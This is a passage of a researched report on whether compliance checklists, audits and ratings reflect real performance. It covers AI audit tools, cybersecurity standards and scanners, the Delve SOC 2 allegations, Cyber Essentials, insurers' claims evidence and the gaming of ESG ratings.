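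Tao and colleagues conclude that relying on these checkers may foster a "false sense of compliance". This is a reasonable inference from the reports, but the study included no users, and a careful user might respond to 20 hedged sentences by consulting a lawyer.

### What professional auditors use

Professional AI auditors seem less likely to work through a list. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners at 24 organisations and collected 390 audit tools. Nearly half the tools help auditors choose or manage standards. These include 75 statements of principle and similar documents, and 41 checklists or other self-assessments. Almost a third measure how a system performs. Only two help auditors communicate their results, and about a dozen help people campaign for changes afterwards.

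The practitioners often adapted existing tools or built their own. For example, some used Selenium, a general-purpose program for controlling a web browser, to imitate users and record what a website showed them. SHAP was the most popular performance tool on GitHub, but one auditor at a start-up was still not convinced that some of the methods in monitoring and validation tools were valid.

Ojewale and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners. Only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit, which suggests that auditors aren't simply working through an official checklist. But 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, which contains the simplified four-fifths rule.

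The main thing practitioners lacked was access to data. One complained that companies usually let in only auditors willing to say nice things about the technology. Practitioners also wanted clearer standards and help choosing between tools, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest a central repository of tools and guidelines. This supports the OECD's original reason for building a catalogue. One interviewee thought a checklist was "not the right answer" but added that many organisations don't know where to start.

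Ojewale and colleagues recruited people active in AI auditing from their own professional networks. This probably left out the people most likely to tick boxes, such as a compliance officer who needs a document for a customer quickly. They discuss "audit washing", in which a company uses an audit to make bad practice look legitimate, but they present it as a risk for future research and did not measure it.

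### A review with "checkbox" in its title

For *The rise of checkbox AI ethics*, Kijewski, Ronchi and Vayena (2024) searched through 4,284 documents and analysed 17 earlier reviews of practical methods for making AI ethical, about half of which concerned health care. They did not study box-ticking directly, since they did not watch any organisation use a method. They use the word "checkbox" only in the title and never define it.

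Their evidence suggests that organisations often don't use the methods at all, which is a different problem from using them to tick boxes. Many methods demand too much skill or staff time, and some come without proper instructions. Sometimes the people who could use them have never heard of them. Small companies find it especially hard to adopt these methods, because testing a toolkit takes employees away from other work.

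One of the 17 reviews found that fewer than a third of the methods directly addressed how to tell whether an organisation had applied them successfully, which helps explain how box-ticking could go unnoticed. An organisation could follow one of the other methods in good faith and have only a completed form to show for it.

Kijewski and colleagues also ask whether organisations will adopt only the methods that help them comply with the law. They offer no data on this, but New York's experience suggests that legal pressure matters a great deal. Local Law 144 created new business for bias auditors even though the city barely enforced it.

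### Voluntary reports to the OECD

The OECD also hosts a scheme in which companies describe their own practices. In 2023 the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework, a questionnaire about how an organisation follows the code. About 20 organisations had published their answers by the end of April, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

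The 2025 questionnaire covers seven areas, from risk assessment and security to methods for labelling AI-generated content. Many of its questions are about what an organisation does, so the organisation can answer by describing a process. It may name a particular test and link to the results, but it doesn't have to report a score. Two companies could both truthfully write that outside experts test their models before release, even if one hired a team for three months and delayed a model because of what the team found, while the other paid for a single afternoon of testing.

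Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that assurance should examine both how a company builds a system and the outcomes, because either alone gives an incomplete picture. The questionnaire mostly covers how the system was built, in the company's own words.

There is still a good case for voluntary reporting. A company may be more candid when an honest answer can't lead to a fine, and New York's employers show how legal risk from a bad result can discourage publication. Answers to a common set of questions are also easier to compare than scattered blog posts. A small developer can borrow ideas from a large one, and a journalist or former employee can challenge a false public statement. These benefits depend on people reading the answers and following them up, which is more likely for OpenAI than for a little-known software company.

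### The OECD catalogue itself

None of these studies observed anyone using the OECD catalogue as a checklist. Kijewski and colleagues come closest to discussing such use, but they describe only the catalogue's contents, which they put at 703 tools in March 2024, not how people use them. To find out, researchers would need to identify companies that chose a tool from the catalogue and ask what they did when the result was bad.

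## Does passing a cybersecurity checklist mean being secure?

Passing a cybersecurity checklist doesn't by itself mean being secure. Auditors certified the US retailer Target as compliant with the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, and the company had a massive data breach that November. The breach shows that a company can pass an audit and be open to attack weeks later, but it doesn't prove that the standard is useless, since no set of rules can stop every attack. Sometimes the rules are poor or nobody properly checks whether companies follow them. Still, there is decent evidence that a few basic security measures, which a checklist can easily include, prevent many attacks.

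### Reading the rules instead of inspecting the companies

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) cited the Target case and investigated what could still go wrong at an organisation that obeyed every rule. They read three US standards line by line, looking for rules that would lead to poor security if someone followed them exactly as written. The standards were the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) rules for agencies that hold federal tax information, the payment card standard, and one of NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards for the power grid.

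Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security, read the tax standard independently, then compared notes. They explain in a companion paper, *How to Hack Compliance*, that they kept an issue only if everyone agreed on it, because they didn't have time to argue about the rest. Smaller groups then read the other two standards. Agreement was about 0.8 for each standard, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. So experienced people notice the same problems in these documents, though they could all be wrong about how much the problems matter.

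They found 148 issues and rated the risk of each by combining how likely it was to cause trouble with how bad the trouble would be.

| Standard | Rules | Issues | Issues rated high or extremely high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | 309 | 81 | 15 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 |
| Power grid | 79 | 21 | 5 |

The researchers considered the grid standard the strongest of the three, though that depends on how you count. It has the fewest issues in total, but it is also by far the shortest. It has about 27 issues for every 100 rules, compared with 26 for the tax standard and 5 for the payment card standard.

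Just over half of the issues (76) were processes with missing instructions. For example, the tax standard requires agencies to check the destruction of every third piece of electronic storage, whatever its size. An agency that destroys a memory stick, then a drive with a million tax records on it, then another memory stick can comply by checking only the last stick.

Another 45 were rules that could lead directly to a data breach. The tax standard describes how to restore a system from a backup after an attack, but doesn't require anyone to check the backup first. If the attacker broke in three weeks ago and the backup is one week old, the technicians will reinstall the attacker's software.

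The researchers classed 24 issues as ambiguous. For example, agencies must review their access policy after any "significant change", but the IRS doesn't define the term or say who should do the review. Someone in recruitment with no security training could do it, and could decide that no change was ever significant.

The last three, all in the tax standard, were rules that nobody could enforce. The standard calls for physical protections such as guards and entry badges, but it also allows staff to work from home. Few homes have these protections, and IRS inspectors can't easily check for them there.

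A few rules are worse than no rule because they reward a company for doing less. Under the card standard, for example, auditors carried out certain extra checks only if a company used automated monitoring, so a company that feared failing those checks could avoid them by not using it. The researchers rated this as a low risk.

### What the experts confirmed

Stevens and colleagues then asked four experts to assess 49 of the issues. An expert confirmed an issue if they had seen it cause security problems or found it in a real system. They rated it plausible if they hadn't seen it but thought it could happen elsewhere.

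| Standard | Who assessed it | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | Two New York City compliance officials | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | An assessor from a member of the card industry's standards council | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Power grid | A contributing author of the grid standards | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **36** | **10** | **3** |

Of the 36 confirmations, 35 concern tax information or payment cards. The grid expert confirmed only one specific issue, that power companies need to keep just 90 days of activity logs although skilled attackers can hide in a network for years. He said NERC's other standards help protect against many of the weaknesses the researchers found in the one studied. He helped write the standards, so he had some reason to defend them, but his objection is fair because power companies have to follow the whole set. The study is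 therefore much better evidence about the tax and card rules than about the grid rules.

The experts' review also doesn't show that about 73% of all 148 issues are real, because the researchers, to save the experts' time, showed them 25 of the 28 most serious issues but only 24 of the other 120. The experts rejected three issues, all of which the researchers had rated as high or extremely high risk.

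One of the three was that background checks under the tax standard could miss a person who had mishandled data in an earlier job. The New York officials answered that they routinely collect records from everywhere a candidate has lived or worked. The researchers replied that the standard doesn't require this, so other agencies may not do it. Both were right, because the officials were judging their own organisation and the researchers were judging the document. New York also had an automatic alert for unknown devices on its network and a board that approved new software. The IRS required neither, so an auditor working through the list would not have looked for them, but they helped make the city safer than the standard required.

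Some auditors do read standards this literally. NIST, whose guidelines are the source of many such rules, insists that nobody should use them as audit checklists, but all four experts had seen auditors do so. In early 2018, three IRS auditors went through the tax standard line by line in New York, after the city's compliance team had spent about four months preparing. A card industry assessor told the researchers that companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection.

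### Nowhere to report a bad rule

Someone who finds a flaw in software can report it to a public database, which gives the flaw a number so that the software's users can look it up. When Stevens and colleagues tried to report their findings, they discovered that no clearly defined process existed for reporting flaws in a standard.

The US government's computer emergency team told the researchers that the numbers were only for software. MITRE, the nonprofit that manages the numbering, argued that a reasonable person would realise the tax standard was never meant to be so detailed, but the New York officials confirmed that auditors were using it to check individual firewall settings. The researchers contacted the IRS nine times in three months and got only automatic replies. Several people at the Department of Homeland Security wanted to help, until another office in the department told them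 to stop communicating.

The researchers had more success with the card industry because one of their partners belonged to its standards council. The old standard covered only the part of a company's network that held card data, so an attacker could enter through an adjacent, unprotected part. The council's working group extended the rules to the whole network in its next draft. The grid expert promised to raise the findings at future meetings, though the next revision was years away. In both cases the researchers got a hearing through a personal contact, which an ordinary technician who spots a dangerous rule probably doesn't have.

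### Scanners that miss what they should find

A good rule achieves little if the people checking compliance miss violations. Many online shops that take card payments must pass regular scans by a company approved by the card industry's council. In 2019 the computer scientists Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao tested six scanning services on BuggyCart, an imitation online shop they had built with 35 vulnerabilities that they could switch on and off.

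The researchers had planted the faults themselves, so they knew what a scanner should find. None of the six services fully followed the council's scanning guidelines, and they certified a shop that still had major vulnerabilities.

The researchers also wrote a simple scanner, ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites, and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. The figure probably understates how many sites break the rules, because the researchers couldn't attack real businesses and had to use gentle tests, which miss many serious faults. It is also weak evidence of how many sites are dangerous, because one violation was enough to count and some violations are much easier to exploit than others.

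The incentives favor lenient scans, because the shop chooses the scanning company and pays for the scan. If one service passes the site and another lists 12 repairs, an owner who only wants the certificate will prefer the first.

### The Delve allegations

An auditor might also check nothing at all. This is part of what anonymous accusers allege about Delve, an American start-up that sold software to help companies get through security audits quickly.

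Many of Delve's customers wanted a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), a professional body for accountants, writes the rules for these reports. A company that stores other businesses' data hires a licensed accountant to examine whether its security controls are well designed and work. Its customers then read the report before trusting it with their data. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, calls SOC 2 a "market imperative" for such companies, in effect a requirement. She also stresses that it isn't a certification. An examination can cover one to five subjects, such as privacy or availability, so two companies with the same SOC 2 badge on their websites may have had very different examinations.

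Investors valued Delve at $300 million in July 2025, and by January 2026 it claimed more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries, according to a newsletter from Inc. In December 2025, a few hundred customers received messages saying that their audit reports had leaked through a public spreadsheet, and some of them began sharing what they knew with each other.

*Delve*, an anonymous exposé by DeepDelver, alleges that the company gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and that it effectively acted as the auditor while claiming that the audits were independent. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the leaked reports appeared to show that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors, with only the customer's name and logo changed. The accusers also say that draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions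 before customers had submitted any evidence.

Similar wording proves little, because many start-ups rent the same cloud services and accountants reuse standard descriptions of their tests. Conclusions that came before the evidence would be much harder to explain. But the accusers are anonymous and were dissatisfied customers.

MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, denied the accusations and called them a smear campaign built on "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, which Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described as "parting ways". Y Combinator presumably took the accusations seriously, but its decision doesn't prove that Delve committed fraud.

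The accounting profession has made no such finding yet either. The AICPA says on its ethics page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor, almost certainly Delve. It promises to act against any members who broke professional standards, and it can refer unlicensed firms to state regulators. In April 2026 it also published guidance, *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026), on how business deals with software vendors can threaten an accountant's independence. It is unclear whether any court has ruled on the allegations.

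If the allegations against Delve are true, some of the harm will fall on people who never dealt with the company. Suppose a clinic chose a booking system because its maker had a clean SOC 2 report. Careful buyers do this, but the clinic could still have given its patients' data to a company whose security nobody had examined. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may also be legally liable. The legal blog Workplace Privacy Report says the affair is an uncomfortable lesson for anyone who uses SOC 2 reports to choose suppliers, whatever investigators find.

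Pawlicki says that most companies hire credible accountants and that most accountants use the new software properly. She is probably right, but she gives no figures, and the AICPA has an interest in SOC 2's reputation.

The AICPA is now revising the rules for other reasons. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds points on AI, including model monitoring and data poisoning, for examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027. Better criteria can't do much about an auditor who ignores them. *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) covers a second proposal, on how companies' systems should be described in the report. This proposal may be more relevant, because a description that has to be specific is harder to copy from one customer to the next.

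### Cyber Essentials

The best case for checklists is Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme the UK government launched in 2014. It has only five controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, a company fills in a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the company's computers.

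In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University examined whether the five controls would work. They studied the networks of four small and medium-sized companies and a sample of 200 known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. For each vulnerability, they worked out what would happen with and without the controls. The controls fully or partly blocked nearly all the attacks.

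This is compatible with what Stevens and colleagues found, though the two results sound contradictory. Both teams assumed that organisations had put the rules into practice, but Stevens and colleagues looked for any hole that remained, while the Lancaster team counted how many common attacks would fail. Security rules can block many common attacks and still leave holes that a determined attacker could use. The Lancaster study didn't cover attackers who pick a particular company and study it for months, and the scheme is not claimed to stop them.

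The government often cites the statistic that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. Certification may not account for all of that difference, because companies choose whether to get certified, and those that do were probably more careful to begin with.

A made-up example shows how much it could matter if careful companies are more likely to get certified. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones have a 10% chance, and certification changes neither. Of 1,000 certified companies, 900 are careful, so the group makes about 19 claims. Of 1,000 uncertified companies, only 100 are careful, so the group makes about 91. The certified group makes 79% fewer claims because it contains more careful companies.

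Certified small British organisations can get basic cyber insurance at no extra cost, while others have to buy it. Businesses that buy cover because they are worried about hackers may well be at greater risk than most. So we can't tell from the 92% figure how many claims a typical uncertified company would avoid by joining the scheme.

The wealth manager St James's Place required the small advice firms in its network, more than 2,000 of them, to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reported that security incidents fell by about 80%. This is better evidence than the insurance figure because careless firms had to take part too, which makes the selection problem much smaller. However, other things may have changed at the same time, and the company was reporting on its own policy.

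The government's own 2024 impact evaluation relied mainly on surveys and interviews. Most certified organisations were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. They may be right, but a company that had avoided a breach for three years by luck would feel just as confident.

### What insurers have learned

Insurers pay when security controls fail, so they have a good reason to find out which ones work. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their records of cyber incidents. The strongest result was for hardening, which means changing a system's settings to leave attackers as few ways in as possible, for example by turning off unused services. Companies that used hardening were 5.58 times less likely to have an incident.

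The result for multifactor authentication, which requires a code from your phone as well as a password, was less impressive. Marsh McLennan found that it worked only if a company used it everywhere that mattered, including all remote logins and administrators' accounts. Even then, those companies were only 1.4 times less likely to have an incident. On a questionnaire, a company that protects every account and one that protects only its email would both truthfully answer yes to "Do you use multifactor authentication?"

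Insurers think some answers are untruthful. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multifactor authentication for administrators' access, but Travelers said it used it only to protect its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The risk of later losing coverage over a careless answer gives managers some reason to check before signing.

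Other insurers don't rely on answers alone. Coalition, an American cyber insurer, scans its customers' systems from outside. It reported that in 2023, businesses with a certain type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim. Because the device is itself a security product, a company could buy one, tick "firewall" on a checklist and end up more exposed than before.

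These figures have the same weakness as the British one. A company that hardens its systems probably also has a competent IT department, which will prevent some incidents in other ways. Insurers also see only the incidents their customers report. Comparing different controls is still useful, because if good management explained everything, the controls that good managers like would all look about equally effective, and they don't.

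### Hospitals that bought the same protection

Corey Angst and colleagues studied what happens when organisations adopt security technology for different reasons. Their 2017 paper in *MIS Quarterly* combined records on more than 5,000 US hospitals with data on 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, contrary to what they had expected.

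Angst and colleagues found that security spending was less effective in hospitals that were symbolic adopters, which buy security mainly because outsiders expect it, than in substantive adopters, which build it into their daily work. Even the substantive adopters needed time to see the benefits. Symbolic adoption is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Suppose two hospitals install the same program for spotting staff who look at patient records without a good reason. At one, somebody investigates the alerts every morning, while at the other they go to an inbox that nobody opens. An auditor with a checklist would tick the same box for both.

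The study's weak point is how it identified symbolic hospitals. It used a statistical model that sorted hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time, and linked the groups to traits such as size, age and ownership. The researchers didn't visit the hospitals or ask who read the alerts. The symbolic group tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious, and less likely to be teaching hospitals. But a small hospital might have more trouble because it can't afford a security team, not because it wants to impress outsiders. The study is strong evidence that the same technology works better in some hospitals than in others, but weaker evidence that symbolism is the reason.

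### Which lists help

The lists with the best results require specific measures against common attacks. Cyber Essentials requires companies to install important security updates within 14 days, which an assessor can check by looking at a computer. An assessor can't check in the same way whether an agency reviewed its policy after every "significant change". But specific rules go out of date faster than vague ones and leave out anything the author didn't think of, so even a good short list is only a minimum standard for security.

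It also matters whether the assessor examines the system or the paperwork, because a policy document, a purchase receipt and a yes on a form are all easy to produce. The insurers' results on multifactor authentication suggest that whether a control works often depends on how much of the system it covers, which a single tick doesn't show. Testing real systems costs more, so Cyber Essentials offers the questionnaire as a cheaper option, which may be a sensible compromise for a small business.

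An insurer that accepts a badly protected customer may have to pay for a ransomware attack, whereas an auditor that wrongly passes the same customer has already been paid and may keep the customer because it was lenient. Professional discipline is supposed to correct this, and the AICPA's inquiry will give some indication of whether it does. Insurers also have a reason to be lenient, since one that asks too many difficult questions can lose business to a rival that asks fewer.

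Harsh penalties can undermine even a good checklist. NERC can fine a power company up to $1 million a day for a violation, and it fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations. The grid expert told Stevens and colleagues that companies can be fined even for problems they report themselves. A company that looks for weaknesses beyond the required minimum may therefore be fined for what it finds, which gives it a financial reason not to look. He would drop the fines for self-reported problems. The researchers similarly suggest limited protection from penalties for organisations that do more than the standard requires or publish what they learned from their mistakes.

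Insurers could gather the same kind of evidence about AI. In October 2026, the AICPA partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). If insurers cover enough certified agents, they could eventually use their claims data to check whether the certificate predicts fewer expensive mistakes.

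## What do ESG ratings show about inclusion criteria and gaming?

A company's ESG score depends heavily on what the rater includes and how it measures each item. Companies can also raise their scores without improving what most people think the scores stand for. Researchers can study this unusually well because several firms rate the same companies and government records cover some of the same subjects, such as toxic pollution.

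### How a rater builds a score

A rater first chooses the scope of the rating, which is the set of company attributes to consider, such as emissions or lobbying. It then measures each attribute, using indicators that turn it into a number. For example, it could measure labour practices by how many employees leave each year or by how many take the company to court. Finally, it combines the numbers, weighting each attribute by how much it should count.

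These choices can lead two raters to opposite conclusions. Suppose they score a bakery and a brewery from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| | Weight, Rater X | Weight, Rater Y | Bakery | Brewery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | 50% | 25% | 70 | 60 |
| Labour practices, judged by staff turnover | 50% | not used | 80 | 50 |
| Labour practices, judged by court cases | not used | 50% | 40 | 80 |
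| Lobbying | not used | 25% | 30 | 70 |
| **Rating from X** | | | **75** | **55** |
| **Rating from Y** | | | **45** | **72.5** |

Rater X prefers the bakery and Rater Y prefers the brewery, although neither has made a mistake. In this example, their disagreement comes mostly from measurement. If Rater Y ignored lobbying and weighted the other two attributes equally, as Rater X does, the brewery would still win by 70 to 55. But if Rater Y kept its own scope and weights and judged labour practices by staff turnover, the bakery would win by 65 to 57.5.

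### Why raters disagree

Measurement also seems to matter most in practice. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared ratings of 924 companies from six raters: KLD, MSCI, Moody's ESG, Refinitiv, S&P Global and Sustainalytics. The correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the scores are unrelated. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will repay, correlate at about 0.99. A company in Sustainalytics' top tenth could score below average with another rater.

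To find out why, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety. They estimated each rater's weights by looking for the combination of category scores that best reproduced its published ratings. This worked well, explaining between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings. They could then divide up the disagreement between any two raters:

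- Scope accounts for differences that come from categories only one of the two raters covers.
- Measurement accounts for the differences that remain in the shared categories when both raters' scores get the same weights.
- Weight accounts for whatever is left.

On average, measurement contributed 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight only 6%. The split depends on the method. In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight was still minor. Making all the raters use the same weights would therefore do little to reduce the disagreement.

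The raters still differed widely in scope. All six covered ten of the categories, including energy and health and safety, but only three covered taxes. Some raters collected data on environmental fines, but the fines had no detectable effect on any company's overall rating, so investors can't assume that a company with many pollution fines will have a poor ESG rating.

Some disagreement about measurement is hard to defend. Public records show whether the same person is both chair and chief executive, but the correlation between raters on this point was only 0.59. On lobbying, Sustainalytics and Moody's ESG tended to reach opposite conclusions.

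A company that scored well with a rater in one category also tended to score well with that rater in others. After the researchers accounted for which company and category a score belonged to, this rater effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that an analyst who covers a whole company forms a general impression of it, which influences every score. Another is that some raters won't give a good score for any question a company leaves blank, so a company that doesn't fill in questionnaires will do badly in many categories, whatever its actual practices. The researchers didn't establish which explanation is right.

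Because ESG raters disagree, a company that improves its score with one may gain nothing from the others. This reduces the reward for gaming, but also for honest improvements. And a chief executive whose bonus depends on one particular rating has a reason to neglect everything that rater leaves out.

### Several metrics called fairness

AI fairness metrics also measure different things under the same name. In the earlier bank example, two fairness tests led to different conclusions about the same loan decisions.

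The conflict between the bank's two fairness tests resembles the disagreement between a rater who judges labour practices by staff turnover and one who judges them by court cases. Better data would settle a disagreement about who chairs a company, because that question has a right answer, but it would not make the two fairness tests agree. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters for lending, and averaging the results would only hide that decision.

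An AI developer may also have more freedom than a rated company, because it can run five listed fairness tools in private and publish only the most flattering result. The bakery can choose which rating to put in its annual report, but it can't stop Rater Y from looking at its court cases.

### Selling the polluting plant

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from companies that sell their dirtiest factories. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 sales of polluting industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. Companies under strong environmental pressure from investors, raters and the public were more likely to sell such plants, and this pressure increased sales much more than it increased closures or cleanup efforts.

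The sales did not reduce pollution. The researchers used the US Environmental Protection Agency's records of toxic releases to compare plants that were sold with plants that weren't, and found no difference in how their pollution changed. They also considered whether sellers had cleaned up the plants they kept, or buyers had cut pollution at their other plants to offset the new one, but the combined pollution of the buyers' and sellers' plants didn't fall either.

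The sellers' environmental ratings still rose by 160% on average, and their overall ESG ratings by 103%. These percentages probably overstate the change. In an earlier manuscript, Duchin and colleagues put the overall gain at about half a point on a scale where the average company scored 0.32 and the standard deviation was 2.31. Half a point is more than 150% of that average because the average is so small. It is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is still a real advantage for a company that has only changed who owns a factory.

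Many sellers kept doing business with the plants. For each sale, the researchers compared the real buyer with five companies from the same industry that could plausibly have bought the plant. The real buyer was much more likely to already be the seller's supplier, customer or joint venture partner. Sellers were also more likely to start new business with the real buyer after the sale. Buyers tended to face less scrutiny than sellers, since they were more likely to be private companies and less likely to have an ESG rating.

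Suppose a car maker owns two plants that release 80 and 20 tonnes of toxic chemicals a year. It sells the dirtier plant to a supplier and then buys the same parts from that supplier. The car maker's own releases fall by 80%, but the two plants still release 100 tonnes in total, and people living near the sold plant are exposed to as much pollution as before.

This is good evidence of gaming because the ratings improved while an independent measure of pollution did not, as Goodhart's law would predict. Companies got better ratings and talked more about the environment in calls with investors after selling polluting plants. Their ratings did not change significantly after they sold plants that didn't pollute, and they didn't talk more about the environment, so the improvement isn't just an effect of selling plants.

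The study can't show what the managers intended, and some may have sold for ordinary commercial reasons. Pressure to sell could also do some good in the long run, because companies may build fewer polluting plants if those plants fetch lower prices. Duchin and colleagues found no sign of this, but they acknowledge that such effects might take longer to appear than the period their data covers.

The trick works because raters look at what a company owns, not what it buys. The researchers suggest that raters should also count pollution from suppliers and partners. AI assurance could have the same gap. An employer might test its own CV-screening tool for bias but pay a recruitment website to find applicants using filters that nobody has tested.

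### Policies, reports and questionnaires

Writing a policy is much easier for a company than selling a factory. In *ESG Ratings Management*, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024) used monthly Sustainalytics data from August 2009 to September 2019 to study what happened when the rater changed the weights of its criteria. When a criterion gained weight, companies' raw scores on it rose in the same month. A one-percentage-point increase in weight was associated with a rise in the raw score equal to about 14% of a typical change.

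A company can't rebuild a factory or change its board within a month. The effect was strongest for criteria that measured preparedness, many of which a company can meet by drafting a policy on, say, data privacy or money laundering. Sustainalytics also sent its draft reports to companies for comment before publishing them, so the companies could argue or send in new documents.

To check whether the gains reflected better behaviour, the researchers then isolated the part of each score that moved with the weights. That part did not predict fewer damaging news stories about the company over the following year, and there was little evidence that it predicted any change in toxic releases over the next two years.

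Sustainalytics might have changed how it measured a criterion when it changed the criterion's weight, which could explain some of the movement in scores. But new measurements should lower scores about as often as they raise them, and the scores mostly went up. Some companies may also have had the policies already and mentioned them only once they counted toward the score. In that case the old scores were too low and nobody was cheating, but the new scores still didn't indicate any change in conduct. AI Verify has a similar criterion, which checks for a consumer communication policy.

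Reports can have the same effect as policies. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (2024) distinguishes ESG disclosure (how much and how well a company reports) from ESG performance (what its practices achieve). Raters often rely entirely on public information, so they can easily confuse the two. Bams and van der Kroft (2023) argue that ESG ratings capture the performance that companies promise. A company can easily make promises by publishing an ambitious sustainability report, but it has to change its practices to keep them.

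The way a rater scores missing information can reward companies simply for disclosing. In April 2020, Refinitiv began giving companies a score of zero, instead of 0.5, for certain items they didn't report (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021, *Is History Repeating Itself?*).

In a simplified example, a company reports six out of ten items and scores an average of 0.6 on them. It then starts reporting the other four, on which it performs poorly and scores only 0.2 each.

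| | Score before reporting the four items | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule (0.5 for a missing item) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New rule (0 for a missing item) | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The company's conduct is the same in all four cases. Disclosing its bad results would lower its score under the old rule but raises it under the new one. The new rule is arguably better because it removes the reward for silence that seems to have led some New York employers to withhold their bias audits. But investors who see the score rise from 0.36 to 0.44 could mistake new paperwork for better conduct.

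Large companies may benefit most from ESG ratings because they can afford staff to write reports and answer questionnaires, but the evidence for this is thin. According to the Kleinman Center's *Mitigating Climate Change Through Green Investments*, many large firms get high environmental scores without necessarily cutting their pollution, but some firms in decline score even higher, which size alone would not explain.

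### Who pays the rater

Companies pay for their own credit ratings, but investors usually pay for ESG ratings, so ESG raters should be less inclined to rate companies too favorably. In 2019, however, the two largest credit rating firms bought ESG raters. Moody's acquired a majority of Vigeo Eiris, and S&P acquired RobecoSAM's ratings business. The ESG analysts then had parent companies that earned money from many of the companies they rated.

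In *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?*, Li, Lou and Zhang (2024) compared ESG ratings before and after credit rating agencies bought the raters, using other ESG raters as a benchmark. Ratings rose by about 17% of a standard deviation for companies that were already credit rating clients of the new parent. The increase was larger for companies that did more credit rating business with the parent, and smaller for those with more transparent ESG reporting.

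The ratings became worse at predicting future ESG news about these companies, which makes favouritism a more likely explanation than the ESG analysts learning good things about the companies from their new colleagues. Such knowledge should have improved the predictions. The bias is modest for any one company, but it had consequences, since the clients went on to issue more green bonds at lower cost.

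Shared owners can have a similar effect. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* (Tang, Yan and Yao, 2025) found that companies sharing a major shareholder with a rater got higher ratings from that rater but not from others. Part of the gain came from positive but unimportant information that the shared owner passed on. Companies whose ratings were initially inflated later performed worse on ESG.

Investors' money can distort ratings too. Many funds hold only companies with certain grades, so each upgrade or downgrade may force them to make expensive trades. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes research on how MSCI, the largest ESG rater, handles this. Florian Berg, who also co-wrote *Aggregate Confusion*, and three colleagues calculated what companies' scores would have been from 2014 to 2022 if MSCI had followed its published rules.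 They compared these with the scores MSCI published after review by its internal committees.

The published scores clustered just short of the cutoffs where a company's letter grade would have changed, while the scores before review did not. Good reasons for a committee to overrule the formula, such as an analyst knowing something it leaves out, would be unlikely to cluster at grade boundaries. Only about 24% of the reviewed ratings changed grade, and nearly twice as many of those went up as down.

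MSCI may be giving many of its customers the stability they want. Berg objects that some investors don't want it and may not realise what they are buying.

### Rewriting old scores

To test whether ratings predict anything, researchers have to compare old scores with what happened later, which works only if the scores have not been revised since they were issued. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner downloaded Refinitiv's scores for 2011 to 2017 twice, in September 2018 and in September 2020, before and after Refinitiv introduced a new method in April 2020. In the second download, the median overall score was 18% lower and the median environmental score 44% lower. Only about 70% of the companies that had been in the top tenth were still there.

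Refinitiv had announced the new method, but it also made unannounced changes. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner compared downloads from 9 February and 23 March 2021 and found that 86% of the historical scores were different, although only 6% of the companies had any change in the raw data behind their scores. Some of these differences may be innocent, because Refinitiv ranks companies against their peers, so a correction to one company's figures can move its competitors' scores. But the researchers attribute most of the changes to how Refinitiv combined the data, which outsiders can't easily check.

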